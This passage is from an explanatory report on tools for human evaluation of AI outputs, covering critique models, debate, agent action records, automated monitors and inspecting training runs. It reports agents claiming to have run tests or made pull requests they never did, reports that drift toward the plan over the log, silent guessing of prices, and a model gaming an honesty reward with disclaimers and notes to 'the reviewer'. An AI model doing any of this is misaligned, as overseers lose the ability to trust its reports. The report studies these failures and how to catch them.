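The theory explains the results for fuller displays less well. People who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts had the same quotations to check as people who saw quotations alone, yet they did worse than unaided evaluators when the assistant was wrong. Si and colleagues' participants also did worse with paragraphs and a wrong explanation than with the paragraphs alone. It seems that making an answer easy to check isn't enough, because a ready-made verdict gives people a reason to skip the check. Fok and Weld partly allow for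 this by saying that results also depend on how willing people are to engage with an explanation.

The obvious step for an interface designer is to show evaluators the quotations and hide the verdict. The system can still use the verdict without evaluators reading it. DeepMind's system used it to settle the confident cases and used the agreement between samples to decide which sentences people should see.

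Some answers can't be checked with quotations. In the maze, a valid route proves that the AI was right to say yes, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. Similarly, a single counterexample would disprove the claim "No US President was ever an AI researcher", an example from Menick and colleagues, but no short quotation can establish it. An assistant could show that it searched and found no counterexample, but the evaluator would then have to judge how thorough the search was. Menick and colleagues suggest giving a second AI the job of finding a counterexample, so that its failure counts as evidence for the claim.

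## Showing criticisms and opposing arguments

A second AI can do the slowest part of an evaluator's work, which is finding faults. Suppose a model sorts 400 surnames into alphabetical order. Reading the whole list takes several minutes, and it's easy to miss a mistake. If the second AI points out that Novak comes before Nolan at line 212, the evaluator can confirm the mistake in seconds.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built an assistant on this idea. The approach assumes that judging a criticism is easier than judging the whole answer. This holds for the sorted list and for many bugs in code, but not for everything. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change, which may raise hard economic questions that depend on predictions about the climate. If the assistant objects that a proposed carbon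 tax would barely reduce emissions, the evaluator may find the objection as hard to judge as the proposal, and then can't tell whether the answer or the criticism is wrong.

### Criticisms of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

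Evaluators had to list every flaw they could find in summaries of texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, ranked by its estimate of how helpful each was. They could adopt a criticism with a click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

Evaluators found about 50% more flaws with assistance. Unassisted evaluators found a flaw in 54% of summaries written by the model and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Assisted evaluators found a flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

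Those figures alone can't show whether the extra flaws were real. To help check this, the researchers had asked people to write some misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so evaluators don't seem to have adopted many more bad criticisms. But even with assistance, they missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the additional flaws they found across all the summaries were minor ones or omissions.

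The assistance added almost no time. In an earlier trial, evaluators found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes by themselves, 1.06 in 5.8 minutes with four criticisms, and 1.31 in 6.3 minutes with eight.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried criticisms on the standard RLHF task of choosing the better answer. Criticisms written by humans made evaluators significantly more accurate, as measured against the combined judgement of five people. The model's criticisms produced only a small improvement that could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the task because it needed so much labelling. A team whose interface collects comparisons therefore can't assume it would get the gains seen in flaw-finding.

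### Flaws a model detects but does not state

A model might detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, they kept the answer the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a criticism of each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the model could put every flaw it detected into words, the second method should work at least as well as the first.

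For summaries, choosing by criticism worked less well, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. It also worked less well for logic puzzles, but better for addition and reading-comprehension questions. (In the puzzles, sums and reading questions, a program that knew the right answers took the person's place and rejected false criticisms, which the estimates had no such help with.)

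Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could have recognised a writing style that tends to go with flawed summaries, so some of the gap may not involve hidden knowledge of particular flaws. Either way, an interface that shows only criticisms leaves out some information. A team could also record the model's estimate and recheck an answer when the estimate is bad but the criticisms are weak.

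### CriticGPT and bugs in code

Checking one of those summaries took a person ten minutes at most, so assistance could do little to help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each program.

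The researchers used two kinds of bug. For planted bugs, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle error and described it as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the easiest bugs out. Natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which were more realistic but usually easier to find, since an earlier evaluator had already caught every one.

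McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train their critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT. Contractors rated several of its reviews of each program. Most of the programs contained a planted bug that the contractors knew about, so they could check whether a review had caught it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about reviews when they had no known bug to look for.

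CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, and secondarily to people knowing too little about particular software libraries.

A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to invent one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate reviews of each program and picked the one with the highest total of

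$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $h$ is the number of passages of code the review comments on. Raising $\lambda$ favours longer reviews, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training. They also assumed, without testing it, that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

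In the team condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's review already filled in. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. On natural bugs, the teams' reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people alone. CriticGPT by itself did not match this combination of thoroughness and accuracy at any setting of $\lambda$. People therefore improved on CriticGPT's reviews, apparently by removing bad comments, even though it was better than they were at finding bugs.

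However, every program in these comparisons contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often a critic leads people to reject good code. The programs were also short and none spanned several files, whereas today's coding agents routinely work on whole projects.

Researchers also tested CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one evaluator had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the criticism in view, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second evaluators reviewed "flawless" answers without criticisms, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the comparison doesn't show that criticisms made people four times as likely to notice problems. It does suggest that a critic can help a team choose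 which answers to check again, though about three in four of its flags would probably change little.

### Answers about climate change

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had people with relevant education rate short answers to questions about climate change. The raters scored four qualities of presentation, such as clarity and tone, and four of content, such as accuracy and completeness. GPT-4 wrote a criticism for each quality. For the content qualities, it also received Wikipedia passages, which it had to quote when it disagreed with the answer.

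To check whether the criticisms exposed real problems, the researchers wrote 30 examples, each with one known problem. A majority of three evaluators caught 77% of the problems (about 23) with assistance and 60% (18) without. The result is encouraging, but the difference is only five examples and the researchers wrote them all, so we can't tell from this test how large the effect is.

The study also compared three groups of evaluators rating GPT-4's answers. Those who saw criticisms reported the most problems, those who had seen criticisms only in earlier work reported fewer, and those who had never seen any reported the fewest. Bulian and colleagues conclude that people learn from assistance and keep some of the benefit after it is removed. This is plausible, but the groups contained different people, and those with earlier exposure also had more practice at rating. The researchers also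 didn't know how many of the reported problems were real.

### Flaws that criticisms leave out

A list of criticisms also directs the evaluator's attention, and an evaluator who sees only complaints about wording may assume that the assistant checked the facts and found no errors. In one of the random samples that Saunders and colleagues published, the task was to summarise why Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, had called for a more limited view of global human rights. All five of the model's criticisms were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals" rather than whether the summary answered the question, and two of them proposed a wrong correction.

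Bulian and colleagues warn that assistance may help people find some problems but not others, probably depending on which model writes the criticisms. If every evaluator sees the same criticisms, they may all overlook the same flaw, and a majority vote won't correct it. Training the model on people's ratings of its criticisms could make this worse, because it gets more reward for pointing out flaws that people can easily confirm. It may learn to report misspellings and neglect doubtful assumptions.

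The studies above mostly measured the total number of flaws people found, which can rise even while people miss more flaws of a particular kind. A team could test for this by planting two flaws in each answer and showing some evaluators a criticism of only one. If those evaluators find the other flaw less often than evaluators who see no criticism, the criticism is drawing attention away from it.

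The interface should also let the assistant report that it found no flaws. Saunders and colleagues' model had to produce a criticism even when the answer was perfect, although they point out that its estimate of whether the answer has a flaw could be used to decide whether to ask for a criticism.

### Debate and consultancy

A criticism gives the evaluator only the case against an answer. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In the lease example, one AI might argue that the tenant can leave without paying, and the other could quote the exit fee in clause 22. If developers train both to win, neither gains from a claim that its opponent can easily refute. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

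Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model knows more than the evaluator and may argue for something false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy also resembles ordinary use, in which a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

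The early experiments with human judges used questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each question had one right and one wrong option. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each option and select supporting quotations. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose. Quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Nearly a quarter of those surveyed had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them.

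*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, tested whether adding a round of counter-arguments would help. A selected set of judges had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not significant. The arguments again made no difference when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

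Michael and colleagues got a much better result with a different setup, in which judges never saw the story. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could read all of it and reveal short quotations, which the interface marked as genuine. Judges questioned both sides and decided when to end the debate. They were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

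To discourage endless questioning, the researchers ranked judges by the score

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Raising $p$ from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the score, which is worth three more rounds but not four. The logarithm also makes honesty the best policy, because a judge who overstates their confidence loses heavily when wrong.

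*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and both people and weaker models as judges. Recchia and colleagues summarise one finding as a warning about consultancy, where judges agreed more with stronger consultants, even those defending the wrong answer, and so became less accurate. In debate, making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

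| Experiment | What the judge could read | Who argued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | The story, for 90 seconds | People | Quotations helped; arguments added nothing |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story, for up to 5 minutes | People | 74.8% without arguments, 72.2% with both rounds |
| Michael and colleagues | Only the quotations revealed | People | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
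| Michael and colleagues | Only the quotations revealed | GPT-4 | No difference between debate and consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | No access to the full story | Language models | Debate better than consultancy |

### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is whether the judges could see the source. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story, so time spent on arguments left them less time to read it. Quotations helped because they led straight to the relevant passage. Michael and colleagues' judges couldn't see the story and began with almost no information. In 91% of debates, their initial estimate was between 45% and 55%. Any genuine quotation was useful to them, and a second debater could supply quotations the first had left out.

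The two experiments also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared showing arguments with showing none, while Michael and colleagues compared two opposing arguments with a single argument that was wrong half the time. Debate could easily do better than that single argument and still do worse than no arguments.

The back-and-forth probably mattered too. Parrish and colleagues' judges read fixed texts, while the judges in Michael and colleagues' study could ask a debater to explain a suspicious gap. The latter judges also learned the right answer after every debate, so they could adjust their strategy. A third of their mistakes came when they ended the debate too early, either after one round or just after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to respond to their final reasoning.

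GPT-4 debaters may have produced no benefit in 2023 because they lacked skill. In human debates, 46% of the judges' errors came after the honest debater missed an argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have used. In human consultancies, 52% of errors happened because the consultant obscured the evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more often. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate's advantage to grow as AI systems argue better. The 2024 results with more persuasive models fit that prediction.

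Judges can also be swayed by things unrelated to the truth. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, each additional quotation made people 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the option it supported. A debate interface should therefore give both sides the same number of quotations and the same space.

### Experiments since 2025

An evaluator checking a real model usually knows which answer the model gave, and the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues' 2025 experiment with questions on law, medicine and Lojban tested this case. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, which wasn't a significant difference. Neither group scored higher than the model, which got 75%.

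The opposing arguments helped on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. In general, people who read them moved less towards the model's answer, and the data don't clearly show that they became better at telling when to resist it. Their stated probabilities also matched the truth less well. Jain and colleagues found roughly the same in their fact-checking study, where showing two opposed outputs made no clear difference.

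This weakens the case for using consultancy as the only comparison. Always believing a consultant that is wrong half the time gives a judge 50% accuracy, while always believing an assistant that is right 90% of the time gives 90%. A team that wants to know whether debate is worth the effort should compare it with simply accepting the model's answer.

Debate has done better at changing mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points with debate and fell by 1.3 points with consultancy.

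*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgements on unfamiliar science and technology topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had access to a hidden text.

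Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. But the debate group had started ten points lower, and the final nine-point gap could be due to chance, since the percentages imply fewer than 100 people per group. Three other groups that read debates also improved, by about 4 to 11 points, although none of those gains was individually significant. Together, the results make a modest benefit likely and suggest that debate can help even when no source text is withheld from the judge.

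People who were more confident after the debate were more often right. In the pooled groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for judgements made with at least 85% confidence, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. A team could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts to review again.

Even so, the people in these debates were less accurate than an AI judging alone. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the right statement 85% of the time before reading any debate and 79% afterwards, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. On these questions, a team with good reason to trust either model's answers would have got more accurate verdicts by asking that model directly than by showing people a debate.

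## Showing the record of an agent's actions

When a model works as an agent, browsing websites or editing files to complete a task, evaluators can look at the steps it took as well as its final answer.

### What the record contains

An agent's record usually includes:

- a plan, which lists the steps the agent intends to take
- tool calls, such as clicking a button, running a program or editing a file
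- the result of each call, such as the text of a web page or an error message
- screenshots, if the agent used a browser
- a closing summary, in which the agent reports what it did and gives its answer

The software that runs the agent records the tool calls and their results. The model writes the plan and the summary, so either can differ from what happened.

Records are long, and most of what they contain doesn't help an evaluator check the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, labelled every step of 96 web tasks. The agents averaged about 12 steps per task, but only about three helped to trace or verify the answer. The rest included scrolling, loading home pages and failed attempts. An evaluator can read a 200-word answer in full, but has to choose which steps of a long record to open, and won't see an error in a step they skip.

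### A guessed ticket price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising web agents. The interface shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

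If the two-year-old gets in free, the calculation is

$$\text{saving} = 4(2a + y) - m$$

where $a$ is the adult day price, $y$ the youth price and $m$ the total cost of the passes. With invented prices of $40, $25 and $300, the saving is $120. If the youth price is really $32, the saving is $148. The agent has used the right method and done the sums correctly, and its answer is still $28 out. Someone who skims the record sees it look for prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes, which is what a careful person would do. The only sign of trouble is where one number came from.

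Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed the guess wanted to handle this differently, using the average, the highest price or weekends only. The agent also made a hidden assumption about whether the family lived in Washington state. It assumed that they didn't for the aquarium, whose website makes visitors tick a box to claim residency, but that they did for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. It seems to have taken whichever option needed fewer clicks. Only two participants noticed the residency assumption.

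Participants didn't always check the agent's work after noticing a warning sign. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed the entry, but the basket contained only two.

### Three shorter displays

The second study tested three ways to condense the record. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A short text cited screenshots for its statements. A checklist showed which requirements the answer met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium task, the agent might have assumed that the family are not Washington residents.

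Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers with each display. They could still open the full record.

| Display | Correct on wrong answers | Correct on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the checklist may look best only because its tasks were easier. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each display had only two wrong answers. The scoring also differed, because "insufficient information" counted as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

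People's reasons for their mistakes are more informative than the ranking. Six of the 12 said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with a flowchart, which shows the outline of the process but not how well the agent carried out each step, so the aquarium run would look fine in one.

But people also struggled when they couldn't see the process. They went back to the full record eight times when using the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One said the checklist's context was "very torn apart".

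### Joining the checklist to the full record

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the text or screenshot behind it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard record. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each one.

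| | Standard record | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the standard record and 37 out of 48 with the combined interface. Even if we treat all the judgements as independent, the combined interface's true effect on accuracy could be anything from about 13 percentage points worse to about 21 better. The study's averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, which people rejected twice with the standard record and never with the combined interface. So there is no sign that the combined interface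 helped people catch more errors, though they caught them about 40 seconds sooner.

The confidence ratings are a bigger concern. With the standard record, people were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so rechecking low-confidence verdicts could have caught some of the mistakes. With the combined interface, that difference disappeared. This comparison rests on 11 accepted wrong answers per interface, so it needs a larger test before anyone relies on it. Twelve people are enough to reveal problems with a design but far too few to show that it leaves accuracy unchanged.

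Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The ticks followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The researchers wrote the checklists and highlighted the evidence by hand. A working product would need an AI to do this, and the AI would make its own mistakes.

### Opening the pages behind an answer

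A link to a source often isn't enough to check an agent's work, because the page opens in its default state. If the agent searched for student flats in Detroit and sorted them by price, someone who follows the link has to set up the search again.

Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL to avoid this. A language model picks out the pages the agent's answer depended on, and the interface opens them as live web pages with the agent's searches and filters already applied and the relevant text highlighted. In one run, the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user who spots this can change the location on the page and find the right flat without starting again.

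Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit a correct answer of their own if they rejected the agent's. They used HANSEL for four tasks and an interface that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources for the other four. The step-by-step record was available in both interfaces.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
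| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time, correct answers only | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

As in the Microsoft study, people using HANSEL worked faster and became more confident, but any improvement in accuracy was too small to detect. The time saving was statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL got 19 of 28 answers right, compared with 17 of 28 using links. Some checked only that the agent had taken the actions they expected, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

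HANSEL's automatic selection also missed about 14% of the pages that human labellers considered evidence, and it can't show a page that the agent should have visited but didn't. An empty display is still useful. In one run, the agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars near a museum from its own knowledge, and the lack of any evidence page would make that obvious. Live pages can also change, so an evaluator who checks later may see a different price from the one the agent saw. A team that stores runs for evaluators should probably keep a copy of each page too.

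### Checking the plan and each action

People can also intervene before the agent finishes. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its success rates are out of date, but people's reactions to a plausible plan may have changed less.

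Three of the six plans were flawed. Among people who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct outcome. Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. It slightly improved the worst plan, from 2 to about 2.4 on a five-point quality scale, but lowered all three perfect plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Approving each action clearly helped in only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, approving actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most still ended up with the wrong trip despite having the chance to stop it.

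### What agents leave out of their summaries

A developer who returns to a finished coding task often starts by reading the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of real coding sessions from a public collection of 5,851 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of its session's actions.

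A useful summary has to leave out most of the log, so this figure isn't alarming by itself. It may also be too low, because the researchers compared the last message with the whole session. If a developer made several requests, the last message may have covered only the final one.

Claims with no support in the log are more worrying. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but the log contained no command that would create one.

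The researchers had an AI judge decide whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle. On 99 of these claims, the AI judge accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%. Their agreement was so poor (kappa 0.185) that the researchers drew no conclusions from the AI's verdicts. A team that uses an AI to check agents' summaries should first compare its verdicts with a human's, because a lenient checker would approve many of the claims that matter most.

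They also tested whether summaries resemble the original plan more than what the agent did. They converted the report $R$, the plan $P$ and the log $L$ into sequences of action types, such as read, write and run, and calculated

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, P) - \text{LCS}(R, L)}{|R|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and $|R|$ is the length of the report's sequence. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads the file, changes it, reads it again, changes it again and stops without running the tests. It then reports that it read the file, changed it and ran the tests. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the drift is 1/3.

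Drift was positive in 38.7% of sessions and tended to be higher when the agent had departed further from its plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of that correlation results from how drift is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains everything the report shares with the plan, so drift can't be positive. The result is consistent with agents sometimes reporting what they intended to do, but it is weaker evidence of this than the correlation suggests.

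In a long session, an agent can also run out of room for its history and replace earlier material with a summary, which may omit details such as why a fix failed. OpenAI described this problem when it released GPT-6 Astra, and it now lets the model keep notes in Codex, the company's coding agent. An evaluator's interface should use the original log rather than the agent's summary.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing an agent's summary alongside its plan and log. The interface could flag a claim such as "all tests pass" if the log contains no action that could have verified it, and mark planned steps that the agent never carried out.

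### Picking out decisions that need a person

An AI monitor could read the whole record and show the evaluator only the decisions worth checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors. One test used 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up when the user wanted to keep it, and cite evidence for its choice.

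Given the raw record, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. They did so in 37% to 61% of sessions when the researchers reorganised the record to show each request with the actions and responses that followed it. With raw records, the average across three of the models fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third. The researchers examined those three models' failures with the reorganised record and found that the monitor's input had always included the relevant events, so the difficulty was recognising which decision mattered.

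Monitors also raise false alarms. The researchers tested the three models on 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't, again with reorganised records. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision and 84% of those without one. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%. If ten of a team's 100 sessions contained such a decision, Luna would find about nine of them at these rates but raise 76 false alarms, which would save the evaluator hardly any reading. GLM-5.3 would raise 14 false alarms but miss about five of the ten.

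The 100 sessions with objections can't be used to test for decisions that users failed to notice, which are the ones where a monitor would be most valuable. Sun and colleagues also tried their method on five research tasks with known problems. In one, an agent had to choose the best settings for a classifier. One candidate got 90 of 120 validation examples right, compared with 86 for the baseline, but eight of its extra training examples were altered copies of validation data. Without the review, the agent recommended this candidate and reported an improvement. With the review, it traced where the examples came from, told the user about the leak and kept the baseline. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have had no reason to object. The comparison used only one run with the review and one without, and the study didn't test whether people judge better with a monitor's help.

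### What carries over to training

The participants in these experiments acted as an agent's users, not as evaluators whose verdicts train a model. Evaluators probably also struggle to find one bad step in a long record and tend to accept a process that looks reasonable. They may do worse than users, since they judge many runs in a row and have less at stake than someone buying tickets for their own family.

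Evaluators also know less than the user about what the user wanted. An evaluator reading the aquarium visitor's request, for example, may have no way to tell whether she lives in Washington. The instructions therefore need to cover unstated preferences, perhaps by asking evaluators to accept any sensible assumption that the agent states and to mark down any that it hides.

A user who misses a price the agent guessed gets one wrong answer, but if evaluators regularly approve runs with guessed prices, training will make guessing more common. Similarly, an agent that gets higher scores when its summary omits obstacles may learn to omit them. None of these studies trained a model on people's verdicts, so they can't show how strong this effect would be.

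Unlike users, developers often control the environment in which the agent trains. They can have a program check whether the basket contains three items, and keep evaluators for questions that a program can't settle. They can also plant errors, for example by removing the youth price from a copy of the aquarium's website and recording how many evaluators notice that the agent made one up. Searching thousands of records at once for the same trick requires different tools.

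## Inspecting a training run while it is under way

Once a model is rewarded for a trick such as guessing ticket prices, the trick may appear in thousands of episodes within days. Developers therefore inspect a run while it is under way, when they can still fix the task or go back to an earlier version of the model.

### What there is to inspect

Developers can check the tasks before training starts. Each task belongs to an environment, which supplies the request, the tools the model can use and a rule for scoring the result. Suppose a company is training an agent to plan family days out, and the scoring rule accepts any total cost within 20% of the right one. Someone who read the rule carefully could predict that an agent would usually get full marks by estimating prices. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

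Once training starts, evaluators can read episodes from the run. Each episode has the kind of record they see for a single agent, but a large run produces far more episodes than anyone could open.

Score curves plot the average score on each type of task over time. If the score on price questions jumps from 40% to 85% overnight, the agent may have learned either to search ticket websites or to estimate. The curve looks the same either way, so someone has to read episodes from before and after the jump.

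Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run. Giving two checkpoints the same tasks shows whether the model has changed or the training tasks have just become easier. Checkpoints also let developers undo training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic restarted from a checkpoint that predated these habits and changed the environments that had produced them.

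### Why random reading misses rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs in a share $r$ of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen episodes is

$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If the agent invents a price in 0.1% of episodes, someone who reads 100 episodes has a 9.5% chance of seeing it happen. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,000 episodes, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

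Someone reading outputs at random needs to read roughly $3/r$ of them for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at rate $r$. In September 2026, Anthropic reported some unwanted behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, the reader would need about 30,000 outputs. The reader would also learn little from a single example about how common the behaviour is or which tasks encourage it.

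### What a filter adds

An automated filter can check every episode and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose a run has 1,000,000 episodes, of which 1,000 are bad, and the filter catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Bad | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

The filter makes bad episodes much easier to find, although only about 8% of the episodes it flags are bad. Someone who reads 500 flagged episodes will find about 41 bad ones, whereas 500 randomly chosen episodes would contain 0.5 on average.

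To find more cases in those 500 readings, the team should reduce false flags. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of the good episodes instead of 1%, the readings would turn up about 237 cases instead of 41. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would increase the number only to 45.

The catch rate matters because people who read only flagged episodes never see what the filter misses. If the 100 missed episodes were a random tenth of the bad ones, this would do little harm, because the other 900 would reveal the same tricks. But a filter is more likely to miss one kind of behaviour altogether, and then the readers won't know that behaviour exists.

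Reading a sample of unflagged episodes is of limited help. Only about one in 9,900 is bad, so the team would have to read around 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If it read 3,000 and found nothing, there could still be nearly 1,000 bad episodes among the unflagged ones, as many as the whole run contained. The team should read some anyway, because a common behaviour that the filter misses would show up quickly. But to estimate what share of bad episodes the filter catches, the team needs a set of episodes already known to be bad, and such a set covers only the tricks that somebody has thought of or found.

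### Building the search

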